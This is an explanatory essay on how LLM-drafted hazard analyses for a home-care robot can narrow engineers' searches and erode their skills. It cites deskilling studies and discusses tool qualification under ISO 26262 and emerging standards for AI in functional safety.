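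In the afternoon, the engineer opens the draft and checks its 60 rows, starting with the most severe in case she runs out of time. She keeps her own hazards in the analysis even if the draft omits them. To remove one, she has to write down why it can't happen and get a colleague to agree, which gives her some protection against doubting a hazard only because the AI didn't list it. An LLM can help match the two lists, but she should check that it hasn't merged the struggle at night with an ordinary collision.

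Some hazards will appear in neither list because they combine items from both. For example, the AI's table may include the worn brake and the weak battery, and the engineer's list may include the woman's heavy leaning, but nothing connects them. After merging the lists, the team therefore needs to go through the woman's day again and ask which component failures would make each moment more dangerous.

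If the team has two engineers, only one should start from the AI's draft, so that their lists overlap less. In the veterinary experiment, the radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with each other more (0.55) than those who answered first (0.49), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This arrangement also lets the company count how many hazards each engineer finds that aren't in the draft. One project would mostly show which engineer is the better analyst, but if they swap roles on each new project, the company can gradually learn which order works better for its systems.

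## Shorter schedules and lost practice

Siddique conjectures that AI drafts will strongly narrow an engineer's search for hazards while they are new to her, less once she learns what they tend to omit, and perhaps more again if she grows complacent. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't test this. Over months or years, AI drafts could also change how many hours managers allow for an analysis and how well engineers work without a draft.

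### When managers cut the hours

Suppose the robot company allows 40 hours for a hazard analysis. An LLM then drafts one in minutes, so the manager allows only 24 hours for the next robot. The engineer still delivers a full table, but nothing in it shows which hazards she would have found in the other 16 hours. The manager concludes that the cut did no harm and makes another. Siddique calls this loop the "time compression ratchet". A second 40% cut would leave about 14 hours. The time savings of 60 to 80% that some vendors promise would leave 8 to 16 of the original 40 hours.

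An AI draft makes a rushed analysis harder to notice. An engineer who writes the whole analysis herself tends to produce a short table when she is rushed. If she starts from a 60-row AI draft, she can deliver about 60 rows whether she has 40 hours or 8.

Cutting hours does the most harm when the engineer's own search is still productive. With Siddique's main values, going from 40 hours to 24 lowers the AI-first result by only 2 percentage points, because the draft has already reduced what she finds herself to very little. With the milder values tried earlier, the same cut lowers the result from about 86% to 78%.

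Siddique gives no example of a company where this has happened, but deadlines affected safety work long before LLMs. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, studied four cases in which safety work reassured people without revealing the danger. One was an Australian government programme that paid for home insulation. Four young installers died working on it in 2009 and 2010. Officials had treated the start date as fixed, which gave them a reason not to raise problems that would change the scheme. An industry representative said he had been told not to "rock the boat" in meetings.

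Rae and Alexander argue that people also search less thoroughly when they have no time to fix what they might find. If the arm's design is final and the launch is two weeks away, the robot's engineer could avoid examining closely what happens at night, even with her full 40 hours.

The company could instead keep the 40 hours and let the engineer use the time she saves to search further. An experiment with students suggests that people may do this when the total time is fixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. Those students reported spending 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching for information. The shift was less than two minutes, but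 it was in the direction a safety team would want.

A manager could check whether the schedule can be cut safely by having engineers record when they find each hazard that isn't in the AI draft. If they still find serious ones in the last few hours, the next project needs at least as much time. If engineers find nothing new in the last ten hours on several projects, a shorter schedule may do little harm.

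### Doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known evidence that people get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after.

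The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about 21% of the original rate. It remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), suggested the heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so we can't tell whether the examinations became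 hastier. The increase is still an example of organisations using freed capacity to take on more cases.

The clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season may have played a part. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before the clinics had AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. A change in workload or patients could have lowered the rates on days with and without AI.

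The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. These growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

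*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

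| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | AI on | AI off, but on for other examinations | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary. But the trial was too small to rule out a fall of about 5 points in the experienced doctors' underlying rate. The less experienced doctors also gained practice over roughly a year and a half, which could have hidden a loss.

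A safety engineer who uses AI drafts on most projects and occasionally works without one is in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors. Her company could overrate its AI if it only compared her work with and without the drafts. The Polish doctors did about 3 points better on days with AI than on days without it, but both rates were lower than the rate before AI. To avoid this mistake, a company should measure how well its engineers work alone before it introduces the drafts.

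### Learning with AI

The Polish doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before they used AI. A junior engineer who has AI drafts from her first day may never get comparable experience without it.

Experiments with programmers give some reason for concern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster.

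In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students did programming tasks with or without AI. On one task, those with AI took an average of 5.9 minutes and those without took 11.4. Immediately afterwards, 14 of the 29 students with AI accurately recalled a line of code they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 without. When asked again later, 12 of the students with AI couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the others. The students with AI also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole, which matters more than forgetting a line of code, since a student can do that and still understand the program.

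An engineer could have the same problem with an FMEA. Suppose an LLM writes the row about the robot's worn holding brake and she approves it. Six months later, a designer proposes a cheaper arm without the brake. The engineer is more likely to object if she worked out for herself that the brake holds the woman up when the power fails.

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. On a test that everyone took without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and they were still 3.9 points ahead on another test a week later. Most of those who used AI had it explain concepts. The 9% who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but had no such advantage when they wrote without it a week later. That comparison is weak because the group included only about seven students.

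Other trials fit the idea that people learn less when AI does the work for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but worsened their later performance without AI. The harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In all these studies people chose how to use the AI, and those who struggled most may have been the most likely to ask for answers.

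Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise the good parts of a draft and learn from them. If so, a company that gives everyone the same AI tool could widen the skill gap between its senior and junior engineers.

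### What people learn by doing the analysis

Besides producing a list of hazards, writing a hazard analysis may help engineers understand the system better. To fill in a row about the gripper, an engineer has to find out how it holds a cup and what happens if a sensor fails. She can use that knowledge when the design changes or something happens that isn't in the table. If much of an analysis's value comes from this understanding, a company that relies on an AI draft could be worse prepared even if the draft lists every hazard.

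Rae and Alexander's work supports part of this argument. They use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that makes people more confident than its findings justify. They judge an activity by whether it changed the beliefs of the people who make decisions about the system, so even a perfect hazard table fails if those people learn nothing from it.

The table also matters less if accidents often involve hazards the company already knew about. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that safety work reasonably should have identified but didn't. The rest have various causes, so a more complete table would probably prevent only some accidents.

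An analysis can pass between organisations without anyone questioning it, as happened with the Boeing 787's batteries. The battery maker drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit wouldn't spread to the others. The test didn't use the final design or the battery's maximum operating temperature. A second company relied on this conclusion in its fault trees and FMEA, and then Boeing and the aviation regulator reviewed the work without finding the mistake. The analysis put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours.

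The home insulation programme's risk assessment even lost knowledge that people already had. Industry representatives had warned officials about electrocutions in New Zealand, but after several workshops the final risk register left out training and workplace safety. The consultants later said they had only helped the department list its own risks, while the department said it had hired them as the experts. Similarly, an engineer might assume that an LLM knows the hazards while its vendor assumes that she will check them.

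People wrote all these analyses without LLMs, so writing an analysis by hand doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. Rae and Alexander also warn that getting the format and notation right can distract analysts from the content. An LLM that takes over the formatting could leave engineers more time to understand the robot. Rae and Alexander's definition concerns decision-makers, so it doesn't directly show how much analysts learn by writing the table.

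A company could measure that by asking its engineers about the robot a few weeks after the analysis. For example, it could ask what would happen if the power failed while the woman was standing up, and compare the answers of engineers who wrote the analysis with those of engineers who reviewed a draft. It could also count the design changes each analysis led to, which Rae and Alexander suggest looking for as a sign that safety work has changed what people believe.

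### What junior analysts need to practise

A reviewer has to notice which hazards a draft leaves out, and checking the rows already there gives her little practice at that. A junior engineer should therefore write some analyses without a draft, then compare them with a senior colleague's and with reports of real incidents. Without that comparison, she could repeat the same omissions for years.

The amount of practice a safety engineer needs is hard to estimate. For colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate. No safety engineer will write hundreds of full hazard analyses, but she could do many short exercises. One might cover only the gripper, and another only the ten minutes in which the robot helps the woman out of bed.

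She most needs practice at the tasks LLMs do badly. For the robot, she could draw the control structure before seeing anyone else's, trace each malfunction to the injury it could cause, and rate severity and controllability, giving her reasons. She should also visit the woman's home to look for dangers like the loose rug beside the bed. If she is unsure how a holding brake works, she can ask an LLM to explain it and then write the row herself. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 56% of the students who were allowed to use AI had it explain concepts.

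Juniors also need practice at defending an unwelcome finding. Rae and Alexander suggest that an inexperienced analyst finds it easier to blame the analysis than to believe the project has a problem. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a computer model predicted dangerous damage from foam that had struck the wing. The engineer running the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a strike. The team decided the model was too cautious and judged the damage acceptable. A junior could start by presenting the struggle at night to the robot's designers, with a senior colleague there to support her.

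An analyst's AI-assisted work won't show whether she is ready to review drafts alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did later without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming practice site, argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in skill. Its results are only correlational, but they suggest that contests without AI can reveal the difference.

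The company could test her in a similar way, by having her analyse a small system alone and then review a draft with known hazards removed. It could repeat the test every year, including for senior engineers, to see whether their unaided work is getting worse.

This training takes hours that the company may have hoped to save. The routine rows about the battery and gripper are a good place for a junior to start, because a senior colleague can check them quickly. They are also the rows a company is likely to hand to an LLM first. The company could have the junior write these rows before she opens the LLM's draft, and count that time as training when it sets the schedule.

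## Why approving the tool does not approve the analysis

A robot company that wants an assessor to accept an AI-drafted FMEA may start by showing that the LLM is fit for the job. Safety standards already have a procedure for accepting software tools. It is called tool qualification, and companies use it for compilers, test software and other tools whose faults could end up in a product. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a page by the test software maker LDRA, describes the goal as an acceptably low risk that a tool error affects the system's safety, either because errors are few or because they can't do harm.

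Even if an LLM passed such a procedure, the engineer who reads its draft could still miss the struggle at night. The procedure therefore has to account for how well she finds what the LLM left out, which is harder to establish for an LLM than for a compiler.

### How the car industry accepts a software tool

The car industry's procedure for approving tools is in Part 8 of ISO 26262, the standard that also contains the HARA. Renesas, a chip maker, points out that the procedure applies to every software tool used in developing a system, including AI tools.

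The company begins with the tool's intended use, because the same tool can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. It then asks whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the product or leave one undetected. If the company can argue that neither is possible, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.

Next, the company estimates how likely it is that something will prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything lower TD3. Later project steps, such as a review or a test, count towards this, as does a second tool that repeats the task. The two answers together give the tool confidence level, or TCL.

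| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (low or unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible effect) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible effect) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means less confidence in the tool and more work to qualify it. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. According to Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, a company has to qualify a tool unless it can use the tool in a way that makes detecting all potential errors highly probable.

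At TCL2 and TCL3, the company can present a record of successful use, assess how the developer built the tool, validate the tool by testing it against its requirements, or show that the developer followed a safety standard. The choice depends on the TCL and the product's ASIL. For the strictest ASILs, ISO 26262 recommends validation or development under a safety standard more strongly than a record of use.

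A compiler, for example, could turn correct braking software into faulty machine code, so it is rated TI2. If engineers test the compiled software thoroughly enough to be highly confident of catching such a fault, the compiler is rated TD1 and needs no qualification.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts development tools into three classes by their effect on the executable code. A text editor is T1. A test tool, which can overlook a defect but can't create one, is T2. T3 covers compilers and any other tool whose output contributes to the code directly or indirectly. These classes don't suit an LLM that drafts an FMEA. The draft contains no code, so a company might put the LLM in T1 and do almost nothing more. But a missing row can lead to a missing requirement and then to missing code, which is an argument for T3. The ISO 26262 question about errors that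 a tool fails to detect fits better.

### The procedure applied to the robot's FMEA

The car standard doesn't govern home robots, but its steps are easy to apply to one. Suppose the LLM drafts 60 rows of a hazard table from the design documents, and an engineer reviews them. The tool impact is clearly TI2, because if a hazard is missing from the final table, probably nobody will design a measure against it.

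The chance of detection depends on the kind of error. If the LLM lists a hydraulic leak in an electric robot, the engineer will almost certainly notice, so that error is TD1. If it understates the severity of a fall, she will probably notice as long as she works out the rating herself, which might justify TD2. If it omits the struggle at night, the draft gives her nothing to correct. In the code-review experiment, developers found only about one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT's review had missed. That makes it hard to claim even medium confidence in detection, so omissions are TD3. The same draft can contain all three errors, so the company should classify the LLM by the one that is hardest to detect, which gives TCL3.

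The company then needs evidence, and none of the four kinds is easy to get for an LLM:

- A record of use is weak because an omission produces no error message. A hundred projects without a complaint may only mean that the missing hazards have not yet hurt anyone. The LLM's developer may also replace the model, and then the record is for a different tool.
- The robot company usually can't examine how the developer trained the LLM.
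- A general-purpose LLM is unlikely to come from a development process that follows a safety standard.
- Validation is the most practical. The company could run the LLM on robots that it has already analysed and count the hazards it finds. But the LLM would pass by finding what experts had found, and both may have missed the same hazards.

TCL3 doesn't prohibit the LLM, and the company can lower the level by changing how it uses the tool. If the LLM only formats rows that engineers have finished, a simple program can compare the wording before and after, which would justify TD1. If engineers complete the whole analysis first and the LLM only suggests additions, an omission by the LLM removes nothing from their analysis. The company could then argue that omissions qualify for TI1, as long as it doesn't rely on the LLM to find anything.

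This partly answers Siddique's objection that current frameworks have no concept of how people and AI divide the work and assume that the AI writes and people review. ISO 26262 does not list workflows, but a company that describes the tool's intended use honestly has to describe its workflow.

### A plausible list that is not a malfunction

Siddique's stronger objection is that existing frameworks classify an AI's output as correct or incorrect and test whether people can catch the errors. By that standard, a draft with 60 correct rows is not "malfunctioning" even if it omits the struggle at night. But the draft may narrow the engineer's search, making her less likely to notice what is missing.

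Part of this gap comes from how the company specifies the tool. The company could require the draft to contain at least one row for every failure in its component catalogue. A missing row for the holding brake would then be a malfunction that a program could detect. But no catalogue lists everything a frightened person might do, and the company couldn't write one without already knowing the hazards it is looking for.

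ISO 26262 already covers tools that fail to detect errors, including whether later steps would catch those errors. The remaining dispute is whether a company may count an engineer's review as an independent check after she has read the AI draft. A compiler's mistake doesn't make the engineers' tests less thorough, but an AI draft that omits a hazard may also weaken the review that is supposed to find it.

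In the earlier example, the AI omits 35 of the robot's 100 hazards, and the engineer would find about 30 of those if she worked alone. If the company assumes that she would find just as many while reviewing the AI's draft, it will expect about 5 hazards to remain undiscovered. But if reviewing the draft reduces how many she finds by the amounts estimated earlier from code review and medical images, between 11 and 27 would remain, which is more than twice the company's estimate.

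A company could keep the ISO 26262 procedure and avoid this mistake by measuring how many omissions its reviewers find when they work from the LLM's draft. The risk is that the company just lists "expert review" as the detection measure, claims TD1 and concludes that the LLM needs no qualification.

The developers of AI tools also rely on expert review. Tetteh and colleagues instruct their LLM never to present its analysis as ready for certification and to state that a domain expert should review it. They also have it attach a confidence level to every hazard and mark each standard it cites for verification. These labels help the expert decide which rows to check first, but they don't reveal hazards the LLM left out.

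### Standards for AI tools

The main international effort on this problem is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. Part 1 will contain the requirements. Its scope, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". An LLM that drafts the robot's FMEA seems to belong to the last group.

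In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the series as under development. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Annex C of the series covers how to classify and qualify AI tools. Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025) reported before a meeting in June 2025 that the working group had not agreed whether other standards should refer to the annex or whether it needed revision. Validas has a commercial interest in the outcome. Siddique criticises the annex, like the existing standards, for covering whether people can catch incorrect output without modelling how the output affects them. The working group could still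 change this before publication.

Documents already available do less to settle the question. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI used to develop safety functions, but it is a technical report, which informs engineers without setting requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside cars. Its scope, reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

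The railway industry's proposed guidance is more relevant to the robot company's problem. The catalogue entry for *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, describes new advice on AI support tools, including checking the tool's output, keeping roles independent, and recording which versions of the tool, model and data a project used. If "independent" only means that the reviewer didn't run the LLM, the advice won't prevent narrowing, because the reviewer still reads the draft first.

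Aviation is also preparing a standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, with publication planned for the end of 2026, according to workshop slides on AI-based tools (ELISA, 2026). The slides also list a third issue of the European aviation safety agency's concept paper on AI, which the agency has put out for comment.

### When the regulator uses AI too

An assessor may use an LLM to read a company's safety documents. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), presented in July at the PSAM 18 conference on risk assessment, examines this practice in nuclear power, where reviewers may spend months on one submission. Stein argues from evidence in other fields and reports no new experiment. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, because regulators have barely begun to use AI this way.

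Suppose an LLM checks the robot's FMEA against a standard and flags nothing. The assessor may conclude that the FMEA is complete, when the LLM has only failed to find a gap. If a similar LLM wrote the FMEA, the two may well miss the same things.

Stein argues that long reviews replace one cause of automation bias with others. Reviewers have time to think, but they also have months to get used to an AI that is usually right. With an aid that is 95% accurate, a reviewer sees 19 correct findings for each wrong one and may come to see checking as a waste of time. Reviewers may also lose practice, or assume that a colleague has checked the AI's work. Stein cites experimental evidence that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. This gives less reason to expect that a second reviewer will notice the struggle at night when both have read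 the same draft.

Some of Stein's evidence concerns errors that people could have seen. In a study of diagnoses by American clinicians, accurate AI advice raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points compared with clinicians working alone, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations to the biased advice hardly helped, as accuracy was still 9.1 points lower. Stein emphasises that the harm was larger than the benefit, but the overall effect also depends on how often the advice is bad. By these figures, AI would lower average accuracy only if more than about 20 to 28% of its advice were biased this way. For a safety assessor, though, a single missed hazard may outweigh many small improvements.

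Stein argues that regulators' guidance on automation is aimed at the companies they regulate. Under NUREG-0711, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewers examine how a nuclear plant's designers divide tasks between people and machines, including whether operators can take over when automation fails. Stein wants the Commission to apply the same scrutiny to its own use of AI. According to Stein, the International Atomic Energy Agency advised in 2025 that users need to be able to examine an AI system's reasoning, and that the level of caution should depend on the risk.

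Stein goes further, proposing that a qualified reviewer form a first assessment of the conclusions that matter most to safety before seeing the AI's. Staff would do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills. Managers would track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's findings, and would secretly insert errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Stein would also make a named person responsible for each judgment, citing experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission. Requiring people to follow a procedure did not give the same protection.

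### What approving a workflow would involve

Siddique wants standards to approve the workflow as well as the tool, and suggests that assessors ask which workflow produced each part of an analysis, whether the AI is good enough for that workflow, and where the listed hazards came from. An assessor can't answer these questions from the finished FMEA, because two tables can look identical even though an engineer thought through one and merely accepted the other. The robot company would need to collect further evidence, and four kinds seem most useful.

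The quickest evidence to collect is a record of who found each hazard and when. For each row, the company would note whether it came from the LLM or a person, when that person first opened the draft, and who changed or removed the row. If 57 of 60 rows came from the LLM and the engineer's three additions all fall under its headings, the assessor has a reason to ask how the engineer searched for hazards. At a minute per row, the record takes about an hour. It won't include a hazard nobody thought of, or one the engineer considered and dropped without writing down. It can also mislead if she rewords an AI-written row and enters it as her own.

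The company can test the review by removing known hazards from a draft without telling the engineer who reviews it, as in the experiments proposed earlier. This tests how well she searches for missing hazards, whereas the inserted errors that Stein proposes mostly test how well she checks what is there. Whoever removes the hazards has to keep a list of them and restore them afterwards, because otherwise the test could leave a hazard out of a real analysis. Using an old project is safer, but then each test might take a full day of an engineer's time and produce nothing for the current robot.

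One test gives only a rough estimate of the share of missing hazards a reviewer finds. If she finds 5 of 20 deleted hazards, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is roughly 11% to 47%. Even if reviewers found every deleted hazard, the company would need to test them on 29 to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such hazards, and on 299 to show that they miss fewer than 1%. These figures assume that the deleted hazards are typical of the ones the LLM omits. The test can't include a hazard that nobody at the company knows about, and engineers who suspect a test may search harder than usual.

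Another check is to have someone analyse a sample of the robot's tasks without AI. An engineer who hasn't seen the draft could analyse only the ten minutes in which the robot helps the woman out of bed, then compare her list of hazards with the main analysis. If the sample is a tenth of a 40-hour analysis, this takes about four hours, plus time to match the lists. If she finds three hazards that the main analysis lacks, and that tenth is typical, the whole analysis may lack about 30. But the sample may not be typical, and one unusually good engineer could make an ordinary analysis look poor. The company also learns nothing about hazards that both analyses missed.

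Finally, the company can set a minimum number of hours for the analysis before anyone has seen the draft, and reserve some of them for open search. This limits how much time the company can save. If it requires 24 of the original 40 hours, it can save at most 40%, well short of what some vendors promise. A timesheet can show that the engineer spent the hours, but not that she thought of anything, and she may spend the reserved time rechecking rows. Stein adds that formal rules won't be enough if managers penalise reviewers who disagree with the AI.

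For one small robot, these checks could easily take more time than the draft saves. In the earlier example, the draft saved five hours on the routine rows, and the record and the sample alone would take about that long. A company that makes many similar robots could spread the work of planting omissions across them by testing only a few projects each year. With only one robot, a company might do better to restrict the LLM to formatting, which requires much less evidence.

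The approval would also need an expiry date. A new version of the LLM may omit different hazards, so results from the old drafts may no longer apply. A reviewer who searched carefully in her first month may search less after two years of good drafts. Stein suggests watching for a fall in how often reviewers change the AI's findings, but the rate could fall either because reviewers have stopped checking or because the AI has improved. The company would have to plant omissions again to find out which.
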